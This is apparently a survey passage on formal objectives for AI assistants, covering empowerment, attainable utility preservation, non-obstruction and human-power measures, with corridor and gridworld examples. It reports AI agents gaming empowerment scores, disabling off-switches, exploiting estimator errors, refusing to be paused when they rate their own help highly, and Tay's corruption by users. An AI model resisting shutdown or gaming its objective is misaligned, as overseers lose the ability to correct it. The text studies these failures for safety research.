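Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use a similar estimator to measure how much control language-model agents have over their own surroundings. Their results show what the estimate tracks in practice, although the paper doesn't measure the empowerment of the people the agents help.

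Their method, EELMA, first converts text into numerical representations, so that different descriptions of the same situation count as roughly the same state. In two text games where the researchers could calculate effective empowerment directly, EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When the descriptions varied in wording, a method that counted each wording as a new state made errors three to six times as large as EELMA's.

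Song and colleagues then tested four models on web-browsing tasks. On three of the four kinds of site, agents with higher effective empowerment earned more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On shopping sites there was no clear relationship, perhaps because those tasks depended on reasoning about prices. Across all sites together, the correlation was only 0.39.

Two of the exceptions are relevant to assistance. A Qwen model left the test site for real websites in 40% of its attempts at one set of tasks, which raised its empowerment score but didn't help it complete the tasks. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. Because the messages depended on the commands, the smaller models got higher empowerment scores than the larger one. By the same logic, an assistant trained to raise a person's effective empowerment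 could earn reward when the person's mistakes produce many different errors.

The estimates can also be inaccurate. The average estimate was 0.154 bits when an agent entered a valid password and −0.112 bits when it entered an invalid one, although the true value can't be negative. Song and colleagues explain that the leftover terms in the two learned scores can depend on the state and the action. ESR treats these terms as constants, and constants wouldn't change the best policy. If the terms vary, the assistant may learn to seek situations where the estimate is too high.

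These problems would also arise with chatbots. Sharma and colleagues call for preference models that explicitly include empowerment, because people's ratings may reflect immediate satisfaction more than longer-term effects. A user who sends every message exactly as the chatbot drafts it would score low on effective empowerment, which fits their concern. But so would a user who knows what they want and asks for it predictably, so a preference model that relied on this measure could penalise good help.

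## Attainable utility: what could be achieved for each of many goals

The *attainable utility* of a goal with reward function R_i is its optimal Q-value, Q*_i(s, a), which is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the best policy for R_i. With a set of goals, each action has one such value per goal, and the assistant doesn't need a belief about which goal the person has.

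Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome, whereas attainable utility covers only the goals on the designer's list. A board of useless switches therefore adds nothing to attainable utility unless one of those goals involves them.

In the corridor, suppose the four goals are to be in each of the four rooms, and ignore discounting. These are the person's attainable utilities:

| Assistant's action | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Average |
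|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTHING | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CARRY | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| OPEN ONE | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| OPEN THREE | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| ASK | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

ASK has the same value for every goal because the person would say which room they wanted and get the right door, with 0.2 subtracted for asking.

An assistant could try to raise these values, but researchers first used attainable utility to stop agents from changing them.

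### A penalty for changing what is achievable

In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli wanted to limit the damage from a badly written reward function. If designers give a factory robot the wrong reward function, it might break expensive equipment before they correct the function, and the correction won't undo the damage. The robot can't know what the corrected function will be, but the equipment is useful for making many kinds of widgets, so breaking it lowers the attainable utility of many goals, probably including the right one.

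Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), needs a main reward function R, a set of auxiliary reward functions R_1 to R_N, and an action ∅ that means doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Q*_i(s, a) − Q*_i(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Q*_i(s, ∅).

The numerator adds up how much the action changes each attainable utility compared with doing nothing. Without the denominator, multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would make the penalty ten times larger. Suppose two auxiliary goals have values of 4 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and 5 and 3 if it acts. The total change is 1 + 3 = 4 and the denominator is 4 + 6 = 10, so with λ = 0.67 the agent loses about 0.27 in reward.

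The formula penalises gains in attainable utility as well as losses, which Turner and colleagues justify by the case of shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing, so disabling the switch raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal. AUP penalises this gain heavily, while a penalty on losses alone would ignore it. The assistant in the off-switch game leaves the switch alone because it is unsure what the person wants, but an AUP agent does not need this uncertainty.

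AUP avoids two problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. If the agent instead compared the world with its starting state, it would have a reason to prevent ordinary changes, such as a clock ticking. Comparing the world with one in which it had never acted would give it a reason to undo its own good work. For example, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the robot.

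This choice has drawbacks too. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a self-driving car entering a bend, where doing nothing would cause a crash. They add that an agent should sometimes undo its effects, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it afterwards.

Looking only one step ahead can also hide a large effect. Suppose an agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so its attainable utility for staying on is almost the same whether it disables the switch now or waits. With a discount factor of γ = 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is 1, compared with 250 if the alternative were shutdown. Turner and colleagues therefore have a planning agent simulate each option followed by several steps of doing nothing.

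### Relative reachability and the gridworld tests

A close alternative, *relative reachability*, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. Krakovna and colleagues proposed it in 2018. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. If s_b is the state used for comparison, the penalty for being in state s is

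(1 / |S|) · Σ_y max(R(s_b; y) − R(s; y), 0).

With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. If an action leaves it five steps away, its reachability falls to 0.59, and the loss of 0.22 counts towards the average. If an action brings a state closer, the max sets that term to 0.

Naiff and Goel show that the relative reachability and AUP penalties are both weighted sums of differences in value. Relative reachability uses one goal for each state and counts only losses, while AUP uses the designer's list of goals and counts both gains and losses.

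Turner and colleagues compared the methods in five small gridworlds. The AUP agent had a perfect model of each grid and 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each test.

| Side effect to avoid | AUP | AUP, losses only | Relative reachability | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
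| Bumping into a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disabling the off-switch | Yes | No | No | No |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two failures of relative reachability have different causes. The agent disabled the off-switch because the measure penalises only losses, and it put the vase back because the measure compares the world with one in which the agent never acted. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with AUP's choices on both points, so the results are better evidence about those choices than about whether to measure rewards or states.

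More surprisingly, random auxiliary functions worked. Five were enough in the crate test, which supports the idea that the attainable utilities of different goals tend to rise and fall together. But each grid had only a few squares and one known side effect, so the tests don't show how well random auxiliary functions would protect a real home or factory.

When the penalty strength λ was greater than 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every attainable utility to 0, so finishing was worth 1 − λ.

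### Why preservation alone forbids help

AUP uses the assistant's attainable utilities as a stand-in for the person's. This is reasonable for a vase, since neither can use it once it is broken. It works less well in the corridor, where the assistant can open doors and the person can't. If the assistant can act again later, CARRY barely changes what the assistant could achieve, because it can reopen the door at any time. The penalty is therefore very small, even though the person is stuck in room 1.

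Naiff and Goel also point out that a limit on an agent's own abilities doesn't cover a machine it builds or a person it persuades to act for it. The agent can use either to get around a penalty on its gains.

A designer could use the person's attainable utilities instead, but AUP would then penalize the assistant for increasing them. With both doors shut, the person can't reach any of the four rooms, so AUP's usual scale would be 0 and we couldn't divide by it. If we divide by the number of goals instead, the penalty is 0 for NOTHING, 0.25 for OPEN ONE and 0.75 for OPEN THREE. An assistant that only preserved the person's attainable utilities would leave both doors shut, because actions that help with more goals get larger penalties.

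Adding a reward for the task doesn't fully solve this. If the four rooms are equally likely, each action's penalty equals its expected return in the assistance game, so its total score is its return multiplied by 1 − λ. The assistant helps if λ is below 1 and does nothing if λ is above 1.

Penalising only losses would allow every kind of help, since none of the five actions makes a room harder to reach. But it would give the assistant no reason to help, and it wouldn't distinguish OPEN ONE from CARRY. Penalising gains in the assistant's power makes sense, because a more powerful assistant is harder to correct, but it makes much less sense to penalise gains in the person's abilities, which the assistant is there to increase.

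### Setting the strength of the penalty automatically

Recent work still uses AUP to restrain agents that have some other reason to act. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, identify three limits of the original method. It requires an optimal Q-function for every auxiliary goal, it gives no principled way to choose λ, and it gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do something undesirable.

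Their method replaces the Q-functions with any scoring functions q_1 to q_N, which can be smaller language models that judge proposed actions. The agent picks the action that maximises

U(s, a) − λₜ · Σᵢ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

where U is its own score for the action and a₀ is a cautious default. It then observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the strength of the penalty:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

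Here α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless steps to cancel one serious violation.

Overman and Bayati prove that, whatever situations the agent meets, its average loss exceeds α by at most an amount inversely proportional to the number of steps. The theorem assumes that the default never causes a loss and that every other action has a penalty above 0, so a large enough λ always forces the agent back to the default. The agent must also learn its loss after each step, though the guarantee weakens only gradually if this feedback is noisy or late.

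They tested the method on text adventures in which players can lie, steal or hurt others to get ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the available actions for concerns such as harm and honesty. In one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps, the results were:

| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 |
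| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates were close to their targets, and at the 15% target the restraint didn't reduce the reward. But a separate call to Sonnet 4.5 detected the violations, so the method controlled the violations this judge recognised. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling an average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

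With this flexibility, the scores may no longer measure what anyone could achieve. Like AUP, the method compares each action with a default and penalizes gains, so it penalizes even an action that the overseers consider more honest than the default. The guarantee also covers only harm that the loss function measures. If the default in the corridor is to leave both doors shut, the loss for doing so must be 0, however much the person wants to get into a room.

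### A penalty for an assistant that cannot see everything

AUP assumes that the agent knows the current state. Nayebi adapts it for an assistant that has only a belief, and uses it as the side-effect term in the design that puts waiting for approval first. The penalty is

(1 / k) · Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ(S)] − E_b′[uᵢ(S)]|.

Each of the k functions uᵢ gives a state a score between 0 and 1, for example by whether the off-switch works. The belief b describes the present, and b′ describes what the assistant predicts will follow its own action and the person's reply. The formula treats doing nothing as leaving the world unchanged.

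A penalty that compares averages can miss a change. Suppose the assistant thinks a door is equally likely to be open or shut, and it presses a button that switches the door from one state to the other. The probability that the door is open is 0.5 before and after, so the penalty is 0, even though the button is certain to change the door's state.

For a single round, Nayebi proves that every optimal assistant waits, tells the truth and incurs no side-effect penalty. The weight on side effects has to be large enough that no task reward can make up for even the smallest nonzero penalty. If the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and that penalty is 0.01, side effects need more than 200 times the weight of the task.

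The proof also assumes that the assistant always has a truthful message that reduces the penalty to 0. This is a strong assumption, because the formula penalizes even changes that the person has approved. For example, if the functions uᵢ record which rooms the person can enter, opening a door has a penalty even after the person agrees. The assistant would then do better by sending a truthful message that leads the person to refuse. A designer could avoid this by choosing other functions, but the theorem doesn't specify which ones.

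The conditions become harder to meet with more rounds. The proof bounds the effect that a mistake in one round could have on all later rewards, and the safety weights must outweigh that bound. Nayebi shows that adjusting the weights can achieve this only if γ is below 1/3, or below a lower threshold when small penalties are possible. Otherwise, the designer has to clip the rewards. With γ = 0.3 and the other quantities fixed, the bound on the probability of failure is over 70,000 times larger for ten rounds than for one, so the learned terms would have to be extremely accurate for that bound to be useful.

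### Leaving the person no worse off

A definition can allow help and still protect the person by forbidding only losses in what they can achieve. An assistant is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals if the person does at least as well with it switched on as with it switched off:

V_g(on) ≥ V_g(off) for every goal g in the set.

V_g is the return the person would get by following their own plan for goal g, given how the assistant behaves. The plan doesn't have to be optimal, so the definition can detect an assistant that misleads people. Suppose someone asks for help choosing shoes and ends up with blue ones whatever colour they wanted. Anyone who could have found red shoes alone now does worse on the goal of getting red shoes, so the inequality fails. This result doesn't require a separate definition of manipulation.

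In the corridor, all five actions are non-obstructive if the four rooms are the only goals, because the person can't reach any room with the assistant off. If staying in the corridor is added as a fifth goal, worth 1 to someone who has it, CARRY lowers that value to 0 and fails the test, while OPEN ONE and OPEN THREE still pass. The definition therefore distinguishes OPEN ONE from CARRY, which the assistance game couldn't, but only if the designer thinks to list staying in the corridor as a goal.

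ASK also fails, because the question bothers someone who wanted to be left alone and lowers the attainable utility for that goal to 0.8. A test that allows no losses is too strict for most purposes, so a practical version would allow small ones. It would also have to exclude some goals. Every assistant would fail the test for the goal of never having an assistant switched on, and an assistant should obstruct someone whose goal is to hurt people.

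The comparison with "off" can also mislead. If a disaster would happen soon without the assistant, even a very harmful assistant might leave the person no worse off. If the person would replace a switched-off assistant with a nearly identical one, we learn little about either from the comparison. A partial remedy is to ask what the person could achieve alone over a fixed period, such as a month.

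*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses non-obstruction alongside *corrigibility*, which requires an agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. They are related because a person who can stop or redirect the assistant can protect whatever goal they have. But an assistant that would obey an order to stop can still obstruct someone if it acts too fast for them to give the order. An assistant can also be non-obstructive without obeying anyone, as long as it leaves people at least as able to pursue their goals as before.

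Choosing NOTHING always satisfies non-obstruction in the corridor, so non-obstruction sets a minimum standard. To prefer one kind of help to another, the assistant needs an objective to maximise.

### Maximising what someone else can achieve

The simplest choice is to average attainable utility over the person's goals. With equal weights, OPEN ONE scores 0.25, OPEN THREE 0.75 and ASK 0.8, so the assistant asks. If the penalty for asking were above 0.25, it would choose OPEN THREE instead. Seeing the person take two steps to the left wouldn't change that choice, because the weights are fixed and don't represent a belief.

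Calculating this average in a larger world requires a list of goals and the best policy for each. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, avoid the list by rewarding an assistant for the *choice* that another agent, the leader, has. They measure choice in three ways:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps.
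- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, given the assistant's actions.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Entropic choice depends on how the leader actually behaves. If the outcome of every action is certain, entropic choice equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and its later state. Effective empowerment sums this mutual information over time.

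The argument for counting states comes from earlier theoretical work on power-seeking. If one action leads to a copy of the futures that follow another action, plus some extra ones, the first action is more likely to be optimal under most ways of drawing a reward function at random. OPEN THREE has this advantage over OPEN ONE because it gives the person a room to enter plus two more. But the theorem concerns most goals, so OPEN THREE may not be the better action for a particular person's goal.

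Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested their assistants on two small grids. In one, the leader could reach an apple only if the assistant stood on a switch that held a door open. In the other, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end, which the assistant could block. With a long enough horizon and enough weight on the future, the assistant held the door open in the first grid and kept out of the way in the second.

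With a short horizon but a high weight on the future, the assistant blocked the dead end. The leader has few places to go from there, so keeping the leader out preserved its choice but stopped it from getting the apple. *AvE*, which maximises the variance proxy for empowerment, failed on at least one of the two grids with each of the three horizons tested. It opened the door only with a horizon of 3 steps, and it blocked the dead end with horizons of 3 and 12.

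The larger tests used immediate choice, which takes less computation. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader collected about as many apples with this assistant as with one that received the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three assistants learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, who caught it less often than when the assistants received the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the leader's choice gives the assistants feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changes only when something goes wrong.

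These are good results for an assistant that has no information about apples or pursuers, but the leaders were trained programs with fixed policies. In both larger games, the researchers also calculated the assistant's reward directly from the leader's policy. An assistant for a real person would have to estimate the person's policy from their behavior.

Immediate choice, like the measure Ellis and colleagues used for code, rewards unpredictability. If the leader knows exactly where it is going, its next action is predictable and the score is 0, even if the assistant has just opened the door the leader needs.

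## Human power as the number of goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by counting the goals that person can reach, giving less weight to goals the person is less likely to attain. Franzmeyer and colleagues counted reachable states, which doesn't distinguish states the person could easily reach from those they would reach only by luck. Heitzig and Potham published their definition in 2025 and reworked it in August 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Both versions define power for one person first, then extend it to whole populations, which the next section covers.

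### The chance of reaching one goal

A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in room 2. The assistant has a model of how the world changes and a model of how someone with each goal behaves. From these it calculates the *goal-attainment capability* C_g(s), which is:

- 1 if state s already belongs to goal g;
- 0 if everything has ended without the person reaching g;
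- otherwise, γ_h times the expected capability in the next state, where γ_h is the person's discount factor.

This makes C the discounted probability that the person reaches the goal. If someone has an 80% chance of being in a room two steps from now and no chance of being there at any other time, then with γ_h = 0.9 their capability is 0.81 × 0.8, or about 0.65. Attainable utility assumes the best possible policy, whereas C uses the behaviour predicted by the human model, so a person's capability of reaching a room is 0 if it is behind a door they would never notice.

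Six axioms support this formula. They require, for example, that C depends only on the probabilities of what happens and is 0 only when the goal is out of reach. The 2026 paper proves that a family of formulas satisfies these axioms, then chooses the simplest and calls this a pragmatic choice. A set of states can't directly express a goal such as "never enter the room", but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that it can if each state records the history that led to it.

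### From capabilities to bits

*Individual power* combines the capabilities for all goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ, with ζ > 1.

Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The definition also requires *coverage*, meaning that every state belongs to at least one goal. The person has therefore always attained something, so the sum inside the logarithm is at least 1 and power is never negative.

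In the corridor, coverage adds a fifth goal, being in the corridor. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, the values are:

| Assistant's action | Goals the person can attain | Sum | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTHING | Corridor | 1 | 0 |
| CARRY | Room 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OPEN ONE | Corridor, room 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OPEN ONE, if the door opens only half the time | Corridor, and room 1 half the time | 1.25 | 0.32 |
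| OPEN THREE | Corridor, rooms 2, 3 and 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ASK, before the person answers | All five | 5 | 2.32 |

The unreliable door also gave 0.32 bits of empowerment, but the match is a coincidence. If the door opened 80% of the time, power would be 0.71 bits and empowerment would be 0.62 bits.

ASK scores highest even though the assistant has no belief about the goal, because the person could name whichever room they wanted and get in. The 0.2 penalty for asking doesn't count, since C only measures whether and when the person reaches the goal. With discounting, delay still lowers C. If asking makes each room take two steps to reach instead of one, ASK beats OPEN THREE only when γ_h is above about 0.87.

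### What the axioms establish

The formula for individual power has a stronger basis than the one for C. The 2026 paper derives it in four steps:

1. *Neutrality* means that only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to. *Independence* means that a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which situation gives more power. Together with continuity and a rule that unreachable goals count for nothing, these axioms make power an increasing function of a sum, Σ f(C_g).
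2. *Preference for reliability* means that moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This makes f curve upwards. With ζ = 2, changing two capabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3 raises the sum from 0.50 to 0.58.
3. *Delay invariance* means that multiplying every capability by the same factor doesn't change which situation gives more power. This makes f a power of C.
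4. *Additivity* means that the power from two unrelated situations adds up. If someone has 2 bits in the corridor and 1 bit from a lamp, they have 3 bits over combined goals such as "in room 2 with the lamp on". This produces the logarithm.

The 2025 paper chose the logarithm partly for convenience and described the choice as somewhat arbitrary, so the proof is an improvement. But it has two gaps. Delay invariance compares situations in which every capability has shrunk, which never happens because coverage ensures that one capability is always exactly 1. Additivity assumes that the capability for a combined goal is the product of the separate capabilities, but this fails under discounting. If two goals each take one step, the capability for each is γ_h, and the capability for both together is also γ_h, not γ_h².

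The capabilities multiply together when there is no discounting and a single step settles the outcome. Additivity is then enough to derive both the exponent and the logarithm. The formula is therefore well founded for single choices, and extending it to sequences of choices is reasonable.

### Choosing ζ

The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. Four goals that the person can each attain half the time count as much as two certain goals if ζ = 1, but only as much as one if ζ = 2. The axioms require ζ to be greater than 1, and the designer chooses the exact value.

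The main argument for ζ = 2 is symmetry. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A person who can choose any of them has 2 bits of power, and a person who faces one fixed outcome has 0. If chance picks the outcome whatever the person does, each capability is 1/4 and the formula gives 2(1 − ζ) bits. The 2026 paper interprets the first case as the person having all the power and the last as chance having it all, and suggests that the two should be equally far from 0. The last case must then be −2 bits, so ζ = 2. This interpretation is appealing, but coverage rules out negative power and so excludes the last case. The other arguments are based on mathematical convenience, such as a link to a standard measure of how likely two random draws are to match.

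The choice has practical effects. Suppose the assistant decides how many options to offer, each leads to a different goal, and the person chooses among them with Boltzmann noise β. The paper proves that power is greatest at about

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

options. An assistant that maximised empowerment would always add more, so the paper concludes that its own assistant avoids overwhelming people. But with β = 5 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 147 options. The person would pick the right one 94% of the time from a menu of ten, and only 50% of the time from this one. For a fairly rational person, the success rate at the best menu size is roughly (ζ − 1)/ζ, so a designer who wants people to succeed 80% of the time would need ζ to be about 5.

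### Power over time

An assistant that considered only the next moment might give the person many options now and none later. The long-term measure therefore covers all future moments. For one person, and with a parameter for inequality between people set to 1, it is

L(s_t) = −log₂ E[ ( Σ_{u≥t} γ_r^(u−t) · 2^(−η I(s_u)) )^ρ ].

Here γ_r is the assistant's discount factor, η sets how strongly the assistant avoids uneven power over time, and ρ sets how strongly it avoids uncertainty. Each moment adds a term that is larger when the person has less power. Suppose all three parameters are 1. If the person has 1 bit of power at each of two moments, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so L is 0. If the person has 0 bits and then 2 bits, the average power is the same, but the total is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so L is −0.32.

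The axioms also allow versions that ignore unevenness and uncertainty, or even reward them, but Heitzig and Potham choose the versions that penalise both. Setting ρ = 1 lets the assistant calculate L one step at a time.

If some futures are shorter than others, the sum can give the assistant a dangerous incentive to end the future early. Three moments with 1 bit each give L = −0.58, but ending everything after the first moment would give L = 1. This follows from an axiom that adding a final moment of unlimited power doesn't change L, so a missing moment is as good as one with unlimited power. A designer can prevent this by running every future to the same length, so that a dead person has 0 bits at each remaining moment.

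Long-term power can also change the assistant's choice in the corridor. Suppose the doors stay as the assistant leaves them and the person is equally likely to ask for any of the four rooms. OPEN THREE gives 2 bits at every moment. ASK gives 2.32 bits until the person answers, but if the answer is room 1, only that door opens and power drops to 1 bit. Over two moments, the totals (lower is better) are 0.50 for OPEN THREE and 0.51 for ASK, and the gap grows with time. A patient assistant chooses OPEN THREE because following an order can leave the person with fewer options.

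### Favouring power without maximising it

The assistant doesn't always take the action with the highest score. It chooses action a with probability proportional to

2^(β_r Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the long-term power it expects after the action, calculated so that uncertainty lowers the score. If only the next moment counts, Q is the power in the table above. With β_r = 5, the assistant chooses ASK 75% of the time, OPEN THREE 24%, OPEN ONE 0.8%, and CARRY and NOTHING about 0.02% each.

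Heitzig and Potham give two reasons for this softness: the world model may contain errors, and the measure probably misses some aspects of power that full maximisation could push to harmful extremes. The 2025 paper adds that some randomness helps the assistant explore and improve its model.

Softness protects well against small errors but poorly against large ones. If the assistant wrongly believed that a sixth action would put ten goals within reach, it would choose that action 96% of the time. A lower β_r would reduce this risk but make the assistant choose CARRY more often. The 2026 paper also suggests using power as a constraint, so that the assistant helps its user through an assistance game but takes only actions that don't reduce long-term power.

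### Orders, mistakes and the pause button

The two papers derive several kinds of behaviour from the objective, with different levels of support:

| Behaviour | Support | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in advance to how it will act | Proof | A perfectly rational person and an assistant that fully maximises power |
| Asks for confirmation before obeying | Formula with numerical solutions | Two possible orders, random mistakes, and an assistant that ignores later moments |
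| Allows pausing but prevents its own destruction | Approximations and a numerical example | Fixed probabilities that the person presses each button |
| Follows social norms, and withholds means of self-harm that the person would probably use | Informal argument | An accurate model of people |
| Teaches useful skills and shares information | The authors' intuition | None stated |

An assistant with no belief about the person's goal can still follow orders, because it can commit to a fixed response to each one. If it commits to opening whichever door the person names, the person can reach all four rooms. The proof shows only that the assistant does at least as well by announcing and committing to the policy it would have followed anyway, since the person can then plan around it. Whether that policy includes obeying orders depends on the situation.

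In the confirmation example, a person gives the wrong one of two orders 10% of the time. With γ_h = 0.99, their capability for each goal is 0.89 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once and 0.958 if it asks twice. Asking once is therefore best, although the 2025 paper had reported that asking twice was best. The assistant always obeys eventually, but only because the example requires it to commit to obeying after some number of confirmations.

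Both papers add that delaying an irreversible action keeps the person's options open longer. This follows from the long-term measure, but not from the calculation, which ignores later moments. In the corridor, CARRY leaves the person with 0 bits from then on. As with empowerment, the long-term measure can make the assistant reluctant to help someone give up options on purpose.

The assistant accepts correction only under certain conditions. In the pause-button example, a working button adds 1 bit to the person's power, but pausing the assistant removes its help. If that help is worth 10 bits, the assistant leaves the button working only when the person's chance of pressing it at each step is below about 1 in 11, according to the 2026 paper.

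Even this result is too generous, because the calculation raises the number of bits to a power, while the definition of L puts the bits in the exponent. With the definition as written, η = 1 and γ_r = 0.99, an assistant whose help is worth 1 bit always leaves the button working. If its help is worth 3 bits, it leaves the button working only when the chance of a press is below 14%, and if its help is worth 10 bits, only when the chance is below 0.1%. The assistant is therefore least likely to leave the button working when it rates its own help most highly, whether or not that rating is right. Carey argued instead for a shutdown button that works even when the assistant's model is wrong. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their assistant might refuse to be paused, and say it is unclear whether this is undesirable when it increases human power.

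### The 2025 algorithm and its test

In a small world, the assistant can calculate everything exactly by working backwards from the final states. For larger worlds, Heitzig and Potham propose learning in two phases.

1. **The person's behaviour.** For each possible goal separately, the algorithm learns how someone pursuing it would act. The simulated person sometimes acts from habit and otherwise makes Boltzmann-rational choices, with fixed expectations about other people. They also expect the worst action that the assistant has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham don't consider this realistic. They include it because it gives the assistant a reason to make commitments.
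2. **The assistant's policy.** With the person's behaviour fixed, the algorithm repeatedly draws new goals for the simulated person and lets both parties act. It then updates its estimates of the capabilities, the person's power and the value of each assistant action. The capabilities now reflect what the assistant actually does, not the worst case.

Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge reliably but are less sure about the second, because the assistant's policy and the capabilities depend on each other. Soft choice helps here too, since a small change in the estimates causes only a small change in behaviour.

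They tested the algorithm in a small gridworld, with a simulated person behind a locked door. The person wanted to reach a particular square, but the assistant treated every open square as a possible goal. It used ζ = 2, η = 1.1, β_r = 5 and discount factors of 0.99. In all five training runs, the assistant learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Moving aside is the most interesting part, because standing in the doorway would have blocked the goals the assistant had just put within reach. Still, the test is a proof of concept. Unlocking the door helps with almost any goal, so there is no conflict like the one between OPEN ONE and OPEN THREE. The test also includes no comparison with another method, and no person who behaves differently from the model. The 2026 paper leaves scalable methods and further tests to a companion paper, and calls for others to check the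 approach thoroughly and independently for faults.

### Knowing how people pursue goals without knowing their goal

Heitzig and Potham's assistant never infers a person's actual goals from what the person does. It ranks OPEN THREE above OPEN ONE no matter how many steps the person takes to the left.

But it does need a model of how people would behave if they had each goal. This is the same likelihood, π^H(a | s, θ), that an assistant in the assistance game uses to infer the goal, so the assistant has what it needs for Bayes' rule except a prior. The 2025 algorithm even uses something close to a prior when it predicts what the person will do next, because it averages over goals drawn with equal probability. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that individual power has a Bayesian interpretation, as a measure of how likely the person is to succeed when all goals are equally probable.

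The human model can't come from behaviour alone either. To learn how people who want room 2 behave, someone has to know which of the observed people wanted room 2, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that people's actions don't reveal this without further assumptions. Heitzig and Potham reply that statistics about people in general are enough and that the assistant needs no data about a particular person's goals. This is better for privacy and avoids acting on a wrong guess about one person, but it doesn't help if the person is unlike the people in the statistics.

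Suppose the human model assumes people can find the room they want, but this person can't tell rooms 2, 3 and 4 apart and picks one at random. The assistant calculates 2 bits for OPEN THREE. The person's true capability for each of those rooms is 1/3, so the sum is 1 + 3/9 and their power is only 0.42 bits. OPEN ONE would have given them 1 bit. A wrong human model can make an assistant that infers goals pursue the wrong goal, whereas it makes this one overestimate what the person can do.

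The designer also chooses the list of goals, which affects the score (a later section covers how redescribing the world also affects it). The 2026 paper warns that flaws in training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and goal sets, leading to a kind of wishful thinking about how much power people have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, don't claim that the measure is a safe objective by itself, and say that an assistant maximising it can game the choice of goals.

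A compromise is for the assistant to weight each goal by how likely it believes the goal to be, and to update that belief with evidence. If it learned quickly, it would behave much like an assistant in an assistance game, and if it didn't learn at all, it would only increase the person's power. The 2026 paper suggests adjusting how fast the assistant learns and forgets to get behavior between these extremes. The assistant would then need a belief about the person's goal, but it could still give some weight to goals it considers unlikely.

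## Assistance that affects several people

The definitions so far involve one person and one assistant. A delivery robot or a recommendation system affects many people, who may want different things. The designer may intend the assistant to serve all of them, or only one person while the others are bystanders.

### When exaggerating pays

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to several people. Each has a private reward function, and the assistant maximises a *social welfare function* that combines them, such as their sum or the reward of whoever gets the least. In the original game, the person and the assistant shared a reward, so the person had no reason to misstate their goal. With several people, each cares only about their own reward and can sometimes raise it by misleading the assistant.

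Suppose two people teach a robot how much of a delivery route should run through a park. One wants 20% and the other 60%. A common form of inverse reinforcement learning produces behaviour that matches the average demonstration, so if both are honest, the robot settles on 40%. If the second person instead demonstrates a route entirely through the park, the average becomes the 60% they wanted. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, show that a computer can quickly work out such exaggerations, so computational difficulty won't stop people from using them. They mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. It learned from users' messages, and pranksters got it to post racist comments in less than a day.

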